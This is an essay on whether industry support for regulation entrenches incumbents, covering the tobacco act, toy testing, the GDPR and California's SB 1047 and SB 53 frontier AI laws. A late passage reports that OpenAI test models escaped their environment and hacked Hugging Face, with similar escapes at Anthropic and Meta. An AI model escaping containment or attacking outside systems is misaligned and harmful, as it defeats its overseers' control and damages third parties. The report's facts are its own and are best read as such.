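Philip Morris's share of the US cigarette market barely moved. It was 50.7% in 2008, according to company results that Snus News (2009) reposted, and Altria's *2014 Annual Report* still put it at "about half". Marlboro alone had 41.6% in 2008, according to Altria's report for that year, and 41.8% in 2009.

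The rivals predicted this, but it is weak evidence that the act caused it. Philip Morris's total share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2008, before the act passed, so the act had little growth to stop. Marlboro gained 0.6 points that year, and a complete freeze might even have prevented some of its growth. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* similarly finds that cigarette companies kept much of their market power from 2006 through 2012, a period that starts well before the act. It also points to another cause, the largest cigarette companies' purchases of the largest makers of smokeless tobacco.

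Comparing many countries gives a better test of advertising limits. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, followed 64 countries from 2001 to 2017. The study compared countries that first banned advertising in at least one medium during those years with countries that already had a ban or never adopted one. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal firms.

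The index rose by 0.06 where countries adopted a ban, or about 13% of its average of 0.44. Mirza argues that this happens because a ban makes companies rely on the reputation they already have, and small companies have less of it. But the whole effect came from developing countries, where the index rose by 0.08. Mirza found no effect in developed countries, and bans that covered only a few media had little or no effect. The argument that advertising limits entrench the leader therefore has good support in general, but there is little evidence that it applies to the United States, which had banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971.

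Share prices suggest that the act did not benefit the industry in every way. It required graphic warning labels on cigarette packs, and tobacco companies' shares reacted to news about the labels as if investors expected them to reduce sales. A court blocked the first set of labels in 2012. Altria's shareholders earned a return of 39.1% in 2009, but too many other things affect one year's return for it to show how the act affected the company.

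The barrier to new products did not keep everyone out, either. Altria now complains that illegal disposable e-cigarettes have evaded the FDA's process and disrupted the market. A licensing rule protects an established firm only as far as the government enforces it, and poor enforcement puts the firms that obey at a disadvantage.

### What Philip Morris asked for

The history of the negotiations is better evidence of motive than the market shares are. Barker, then a law student, wrote before the act passed and was hostile to it, but drew on a study of Philip Morris's internal documents by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone. The documents show that the company's staff helped write legislation, and that the company criticized two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress.

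Philip Morris also wanted protection from lawsuits. When a draft in 2000 left out a provision overriding certain damages claims under state law, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power "to kill this bill". But the act it supported in 2009 expressly preserved state product-liability law. The company had either changed its mind or decided that the rest of the bill was worth supporting without that protection.

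It did get a ceiling. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a public-health critique from 2009, objects that the act stops states from setting their own standards for tobacco products, except on fire safety. Fire safety shows why this mattered, since states had developed standards for cigarettes while the industry was blocking federal ones. The critique also warns that companies have grounds to sue because the FDA must consider whether a rule is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. The bill that Barker analyzed let only Congress ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine.

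Carpenter and Moss require evidence that an industry intended to shift policy in its favor, and the tobacco documents come much closer to providing it than a public endorsement could. The documents also point to reputation as a motive, since Philip Morris hoped regulation would improve its poor public image. But they do not establish whether the public was worse off. The FDA had no authority over cigarettes before 2009, when it gained a great deal. If there was capture, it may have been only weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

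### Mattel and the cost of testing a toy

In 2007, Mattel recalled about 20 million toys worldwide. Some had lead in their paint, and many more had small magnets that could come loose and injure a child who swallowed them. Mattel then supported a federal requirement for independent testing. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 limited lead in children's products and required makers to have them tested by a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The act passed the House by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, so Mattel's support was probably not decisive.

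Testing is a fixed cost for each kind of toy. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small makers, said that laboratories were charging up to $4,000 to test one kind. At that price, testing adds 2 cents per toy to a production run of 200,000, but $20 per toy to a run of 200, which could be more than the toy sells for. A craftsman who made small numbers of ten designs would have to pay for ten sets of tests. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 and blamed the cost of testing.

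Mattel, whose recalls had helped to bring about the act, found a cheaper way to comply with it. The act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the commission found that this would protect consumers at least as well as using an outside one, and if the laboratory had safeguards against pressure from management. In 2009, the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Any company could apply on the same terms, but the provision was useful only to companies that already had a laboratory or could afford to build one. Craftsmen who couldn't had to pay for outside testing, even if they had never recalled a product.

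Congress gave small makers relief in August 2011. A company with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products can now register as a small-batch manufacturer. It can then skip outside testing under several standards, including the general toy standard, for products of which it makes no more than 7,500 units a year. It still has to meet those standards, and it still needs outside tests for the dangers Congress considered most serious, such as lead in paint and small parts that could choke a child. Until then, the commission had postponed enforcement of many testing requirements, which spared small makers some of the cost but left them unsure for almost three years what they would have to pay.

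The law clearly hurt small makers, but it is much less clear that this helped Mattel. A firm gains from its rivals' higher costs only if prices rise enough to cover its own added costs, and a few hundred craftsmen selling wooden trains have almost no influence on the price of a Barbie. Mattel's largest competitor, Hasbro, could spread testing costs over millions of toys just as Mattel could. A simpler explanation for Mattel's support is that it needed parents to trust toys again, and a federal testing requirement could help with that more than its own promises could. The permission to use its own laboratories looks more self-interested, since it lowered costs only for Mattel and any other firms that had laboratories.

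### Data protection and concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires organizations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It gives small organizations little relief. Those with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but generally only if they handle personal data occasionally and with little risk.

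Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterward, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data and from the growing relative shares of companies that Google and Facebook owned.

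A vendor can gain market share and still lose business. If total use falls by 15%, a vendor's share must rise by about 18% to keep the same number of websites (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after, also found that concentration rose. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share. This helps explain why a company might fight a rule that would increase its share, and why rising concentration does not prove that the largest firm wanted the rule.

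The effect Johnson and colleagues found was also partly temporary. By the end of 2018, both the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared overall, though they persisted for advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely. Websites may have overreacted at first and then relaxed when regulators issued few fines. A study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have found much more harm to competition from the GDPR than one that continued until the winter.

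The GDPR seems to have hurt apps more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and they found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The missing new apps matter more than the exits because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Their model implies that the GDPR reduces users' long-run benefit from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

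Those numbers are less certain than the ones for websites. The app store is global, so no similar store outside the GDPR's reach could serve as a comparison. Google also changed its rules during this period. From August 2018, for example, it required new apps to be built for a recent version of Android, which could have discouraged some developers regardless of European law. A sudden wave of exits around May 2018 is good evidence that the GDPR had an effect, but some of the later fall in new apps may have had other causes.

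### How often do technology companies seek barriers?

The policy analyst Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies, unlike Philip Morris, have very seldom lobbied in recent decades for "regulatory moats" to keep competitors out. Ball accepts that companies often shape the rules that bind them, but worries more that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, would use a central AI regulator to slow a technology that threatens their incomes.

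The claim is plausible, and the industry's resistance to the GDPR fits it. But Ball supports it only in a footnote, by saying that large technology firms have tended to exploit existing rules instead of seeking new ones and quoting the legal scholar Lina Khan on how Amazon grew by avoiding the reach of antitrust law. Amazon's history alone can't show how often the industry lobbies for new rules.

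There are also counterexamples. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, proposed to Congress that online platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, and critics said that smaller platforms would struggle to build them. But Zuckerberg also suggested that the requirement depend on a platform's size, so his proposal can be read in the same two ways as Anthropic's support for thresholds. Barker mentions carmakers that backed higher fuel-efficiency standards and mortgage bankers that wanted federal rules on predatory lending. Ball may be right that technology companies rarely make such requests, but they aren't unusual for large companies in general.

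### Rules that only require disclosure

The tobacco, toy and privacy rules all did more than make companies publish information. Financial reporting rules are closer to the AI laws in this respect, and research on them has more mixed findings.

Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied the OTC Bulletin Board, a US service that quoted prices for the shares of small companies. A rule change around 2000 required every company on it to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The cost left small companies that had not been filing worse off and drove many of them off the service. Companies that were already filing faced no added costs, and their share prices rose and their shares became permanently easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz suggest that disclosure by some companies benefits the others, perhaps because investors come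 to trust the whole market more.

More encouragingly, *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (Breuer, 2021) found that disclosure by more firms in an industry led to more competition, though it did not make the industry measurably more efficient. Published accounts can show a potential entrant where the profits are and how an established firm operates. European countries require companies above certain sizes to publish fuller accounts than smaller ones. Because typical company sizes differ between industries, the same threshold covers many firms in one industry and few in another, and Breuer used these differences to estimate the effect.

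### What carries over to a disclosure law that exempts small firms

The strongest barrier in the tobacco act was the requirement to get permission to sell a new product, which the three state AI laws do not impose. The tobacco case would become much more relevant if a law required the government to approve each model, especially if it exempted models already on sale.

The toy case supports exempting small firms from the start, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, instead of adding an exemption after some have left the market. The rules on how firms comply also matter, since Mattel benefited from a law that accepted testing capacity it already had. An AI law may similarly benefit developers if it accepts whatever safety frameworks they have already written, though a competitor can write a document far more cheaply than it can build a laboratory.

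Small AI developers that are exempt from disclosure laws might still lose customers to large ones. Under the GDPR, websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have preferred to keep large ones because a website could be held responsible for a vendor's mistake. A bank that buys AI services could likewise ask an exempt startup for the same safety documents that large developers must publish, or buy from a large developer to avoid having to ask. This pressure should be weaker for AI, because the state disclosure laws do not make customers responsible for a developer's failure to comply. The startup could also copy the parts of published frameworks that customers care about instead of working them out itself.

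## California, 2024 to 2025: which developers backed SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a developer's precautions as inadequate, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow precautions they choose themselves. Many of the same companies and trade groups took sides on both bills, so comparing their positions can show how much those positions depended on how strict the bill was.

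### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety and security protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties, and SB 1047 would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

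Under SB 1047, if a model caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to step in before anyone was hurt. The biggest difference from SB 53 is that a developer could have followed its own safety plan and still broken the law if the plan was not good enough.

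### The changes Anthropic requested

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It mainly objected to letting the state judge a company's precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product, so it doubted that a new state agency could write good standards.

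It proposed that developers publish a safety plan and decide for themselves what went into it. The state could penalize them for not publishing the plan, not following it or lying about it. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Legislators amended SB 1047 in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, lists the changes. That list and Anthropic's next letter show what happened to the company's main requests.

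| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over three of its tasks |
| Before any harm, penalize only missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent risks | Fines only for actual harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Count the quality of the plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
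| Remove the penalty of perjury | Adopted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Adopted |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if that is more, on adapting a model | Exemption below $10 million |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Rejected |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly rejected |

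The legislators went further on fines than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state fine a developer that published nothing or lied about its plan, even if no one was in danger.

In an August 21 letter from Amodei to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign. It thought the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and noted that some competitors still had no safety framework, while others were vague about theirs. It also warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It therefore also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 later left out.

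### The opposition, Musk and the veto

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, since weapons risks were a matter of national security and a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to enforcement by state agencies, it did not identify any precaution as too expensive or ineffective. Amodei addressed the argument for federal regulation in his own letter, where he doubted that Congress would act in time.

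Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation" and discourage the release of open models such as its Llama. In a letter quoted by GovTech, Meta also complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be responsible for what other people did with their technology. A coalition letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) went further, arguing that the liability risk would rule out open releases of large models.

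Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) made the broader complaint to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator, which claimed that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech". They also feared that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this, since the perjury clause punished lying about a model's design or tests, and the August amendments removed the clause anyway.

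Supporters answered that the $100 million threshold exempted nearly all startups. The best argument that SB 1047 would still harm small companies was that many startups build on models that larger companies release for free. If Meta had stopped releasing Llama, these startups would have lost a valuable model even though the bill imposed no duties on them.

Elon Musk was the only head of a rival developer to back the bill publicly. Fortune (2024) reported that on August 26 he called it "a tough call" but wrote that California should probably pass it, citing the "risk to the public" and his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. His company xAI competed with OpenAI but was also developing large models, so his motives are as hard to separate as Anthropic's.

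SB 1047 passed the Senate 29 to 9 (Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. But he disagreed that California had no role in addressing national security risks, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

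Newsom's objection that SB 1047 regulated models by size does not explain why he accepted SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. SB 53's duties are lighter overall than SB 1047's, and that difference, or the weaker opposition that resulted, probably mattered more. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 industry-side opponents had argued against SB 1047 in Sacramento before he vetoed it.

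### The working group and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047.

In its final report, published on June 17, 2025, the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", but did not endorse a bill. Developers would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and outside evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers would help the state check those disclosures. The group cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a reason to make companies disclose their own research on risk. With this approach, the legislature could decide how much developers should reveal about the precautions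 they had chosen, instead of having to decide which precautions were good enough.

Wiener adopted this approach on July 9, when he announced amendments to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). He also wrote to several AI companies to ask for suggestions. The July version would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection postponed the audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

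### OpenAI's request to count other commitments

OpenAI's letter to Newsom of August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

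The request was reasonable in one respect, because writing the same report for several governments wastes effort. But granting it would have denied the public most of what SB 53 offered. Companies disclose their safety plans to EU regulators privately, as Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* pointed out, while SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs. OpenAI (2025) also wanted California to exempt small developers, and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the state environmental law that it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

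The enacted law includes a much narrower provision. For incident reporting, it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's rules. The EU code would not qualify. It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter influenced the provision.

### What legislators cut, and who asked them to

Wiener and his colleagues narrowed the bill considerably between July and September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

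| Subject | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside compliance audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Legislature must make them, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
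| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |

The amendments also stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

It is hard to tell who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press requested the legislative records and received letters sent to committees, but the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

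The whistleblower changes have the clearest origin. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the risk that protected whistleblowers would expose trade secrets or cause bad publicity. Gandhi did not name the companies. Another change reduced the detail that developers must disclose, and Gizmodo, citing Politico, attributes it partly to the technology industry. San Francisco Public Press also mentions a Rolling Stone report that Andreessen Horowitz worked to weaken SB 53, but does not say which provisions the firm wanted changed.

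The final version of SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal without the liability provisions. Developers write their own plans, and the state enforces requirements to publish them, be honest and follow them. The reporting deadline is 15 days, and contractors get no whistleblower protection. The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic asked for the 2025 cuts. The trade groups wanted many of the same things, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already given Wiener a good reason to write a milder bill.

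### The trade groups' remaining objections

Trade groups still opposed SB 53 after the cuts. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were among those that opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not name Google or Meta, but according to Gizmodo, the members of the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association include companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta.

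In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They argued that quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and might reach criminals or foreign governments. They wanted the bill to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. They also saw no need for special whistleblower rules for one industry.

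Their lead argument was that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". Opponents of SB 1047 had warned in 2024 that it would crush startups, but these groups complained that SB 53 required too little of small developers. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build very capable models. Still, following the groups' advice would have moved costs onto small companies, which is what critics accuse Anthropic of wanting.

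### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last amendments. In the announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier developers already followed, and praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its main reason was the level-playing-field argument that, without a mandate, competition might increasingly tempt developers of powerful models to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure.

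This argument is plausible, but in 2025 it was a prediction. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices but gave no example of a developer that had cut back its disclosures under competitive pressure. The bill also addresses only part of the problem, because developers can still weaken their published frameworks.

Anthropic also listed three ways in which it wanted to build on the law:

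- The computing threshold was acceptable as a start but might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The last of these is close to a power that legislators had just taken from the attorney general. It also goes further than Anthropic's position in 2024 that the state should be able to raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. But Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits, the $10 million penalty or the protection for contractors.

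The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). When Newsom signed it, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law responded to the working group's recommendations and filled a gap left by the federal government. KQED, by contrast, headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

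### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI later welcomed state laws like SB 53. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* quotes it as saying that states were "playing an important role in building a national framework". This was partly consistent with its earlier position, since OpenAI had always wanted uniform rules and SB 53 had become the text that other states could copy.

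On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that none of these incidents triggered the law's reporting rules and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. OpenAI wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development and to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law amended "to expand safeguards".

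The September 2025 amendments had limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, so the industry's objections may have helped create the gap. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, though Anthropic had listed improvements before it passed.

### Who strengthened the bills, and how rivals reacted

Anthropic mostly weakened SB 1047, but its requests do not look like an attempt to kill the bill. It wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes, and a company seeking only to protect itself would have tried to remove that liability. It also told Newsom that the amended bill was probably worth having, although legislators had rejected several of its requests and a veto would have left Anthropic with no new duties. A company trying to head off strict rules would have done better to keep quiet or join OpenAI in opposing the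 bill. Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 is better evidence of its sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, which came five days before the final vote on a law that was much cheaper to comply with.

One part of Anthropic's position in 2024 does fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, because liability for misuse by others threatens Meta, which lets people download Llama, more than it threatens a developer of closed models. But Anthropic also asked for a generous exemption for people who adapt existing models, which would have made open models more attractive to build on. For a model that cost $500 million, its proposal would have exempted anyone who spent less than $50 million on adapting it, five times the limit that legislators adopted.

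It is unclear whether Anthropic's "technical assistance" strengthened or weakened SB 53. The bill's higher revenue threshold freed developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heaviest duties. That was a poor outcome for a company hoping to burden smaller competitors, but Anthropic still endorsed the bill. OpenAI tried to reduce its own obligations in 2025, then in 2026 proposed new ones that would also apply to Anthropic and Meta. The proposal followed an embarrassing incident at OpenAI, so it may have been partly an effort to repair the company's reputation or to influence rules that were coming anyway.

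Anthropic's rivals opposed SB 1047, as one would expect if the bill threatened to raise their costs, but this does not show that they feared losing ground to Anthropic. Google and Meta were far larger than Anthropic and could easily have paid for audits and paperwork. They had more to fear from liability and limits on what they could release.

Every opponent of SB 53 on the committee's list was an association, and the only frontier developer listed was Anthropic, which supported the bill. Two AI startups, Elicit and Scorecard, also supported it, though it would have cost them nothing unless they trained a frontier model. OpenAI's later request to expand the law suggests that the law did not put it at a serious disadvantage to Anthropic. SB 53 could most plausibly hurt developers that have just passed $500 million in revenue or expect to soon, and none of them registered a position under its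 own name.

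## What SB 53 added to existing practice, and who bears the cost

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalize what Anthropic and other developers already did. Critics could reply that a company risks nothing by supporting a law it already obeys, and much of the evidence fits that reply. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently enough. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the companies subject to the law were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

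These descriptions are accurate for safety frameworks, but SB 53 also created duties to report to the state, which were new for every developer.

### Five developers' practice

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed outside comparison, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence that the institute gathered up to June 3, 2026. By then, SB 53 had been in force for five months, so some of the practices below may be responses to it. The winter 2025 grades come from the last edition before the law took effect.

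| Duty under SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | First in 2023 | First in 2023 | First in 2024 | First in 2025 | First in 2025 |
| Reports on new models and their risks | Documented testing | Documented testing, broadest range of risks | Documented testing, less detailed reports | Some testing, none for manipulation | Large gaps |
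| Incident reports to the state | New | New | New | New | New |
| Quarterly summaries to the state of risks from internal use | New | New | New | New | New |
| Whistleblower channel | Published policy | Published policy | Partial information | Partial information | No published policy |
| *Overall grade, winter 2025* | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| *Overall grade, July 2026* | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The grades are less reliable than the facts about which documents exist. Reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The 2026 edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall in xAI's grade.

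None of the five had to write its first framework because of SB 53. But they had to make sure their existing documents covered everything the law lists, and the law firm ZwillGen warned that policies and model reports might need more detail. In 2026, a false statement in what had been public relations material could bring a penalty, so lawyers had more to check.

The summaries of risks from internal use probably added the most to existing practice. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and OpenAI said it had finished that testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Before the law, no developer was regularly sending California an account of these risks, so the duty was new even for Anthropic. But the summaries are confidential, so customers can't use them to compare developers.

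The whistleblower rules also went beyond what the leading companies did. Reviewers found that even the best policies were weak on what happens after an employee reports a concern. SB 53 requires monthly updates, which address part of this problem. But the law doesn't require a developer to publish its whistleblower policy, so xAI could have a lawful channel that outsiders don't know about.

Anthropic therefore had less to change than Meta or xAI, which fits both the self-interested and the sincere explanation of its support. So far, SB 53 doesn't seem to force developers with thin practices to improve them very much. xAI updated its framework, but reviewers found that the framework still named nobody with authority to decide on a release and did not connect its risk thresholds to release decisions. A weak framework can satisfy SB 53 as long as it addresses the required subjects and the developer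 follows it.

xAI has fought other state AI laws in court. As Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, explains, it sued in late 2025 to block a California law on disclosing training data, and in April 2026 it challenged Colorado's AI Act. Neither suit concerns SB 53. Information about training data may help a competitor, while a developer can mostly choose what its safety framework gives away.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

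SB 53 lets developers rewrite the frameworks it makes them follow, and a change at Anthropic shows how much this leaves open.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a promise to consider pausing, under conditions that depend on what its competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause.

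SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and it could not have prevented the change. Anthropic had already published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). If the pause commitment was only in the voluntary policy, the duty to follow the compliance framework did not apply to it. If it was also in the compliance framework, Anthropic had to announce and explain the revision, but no official could block it.

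The revision gives some support to the level-playing-field argument. In September 2025, Anthropic predicted that competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety. Five months later, it weakened one of its own commitments and made competitors' conduct part of the test. But only a law that set a minimum standard could have prevented this.

The revision also counts against the claim that Anthropic used SB 53 to force its own practices on its rivals, since the law did not hold even Anthropic to them. A critic could answer that Anthropic liked the law because it was so flexible, and its December 2025 statement did praise SB 53 for "preserving flexibility" in how developers carry out their safety measures. Liking the law for that reason would be a sign of capture that weakens rules, though a company might also want flexibility because nobody knows yet which safeguards will work.

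The law does set some more basic limits. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether or change it in secret, and it can't lawfully ignore a commitment that is still in force. These limits would matter most if a company came under new leadership that cared less about safety.

### How many developers the law covers

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also says that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted a few that had, including models from OpenAI and xAI. The disagreement is hard to settle because outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing power a developer used. Carnegie's count is more plausible, because the threshold includes fine-tuning and the largest developers were already training at about that scale.

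The companies in the index fall into three groups, and startups make up a fourth.

| Developers | Published framework in mid-2026? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Yes | All duties for any that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations |
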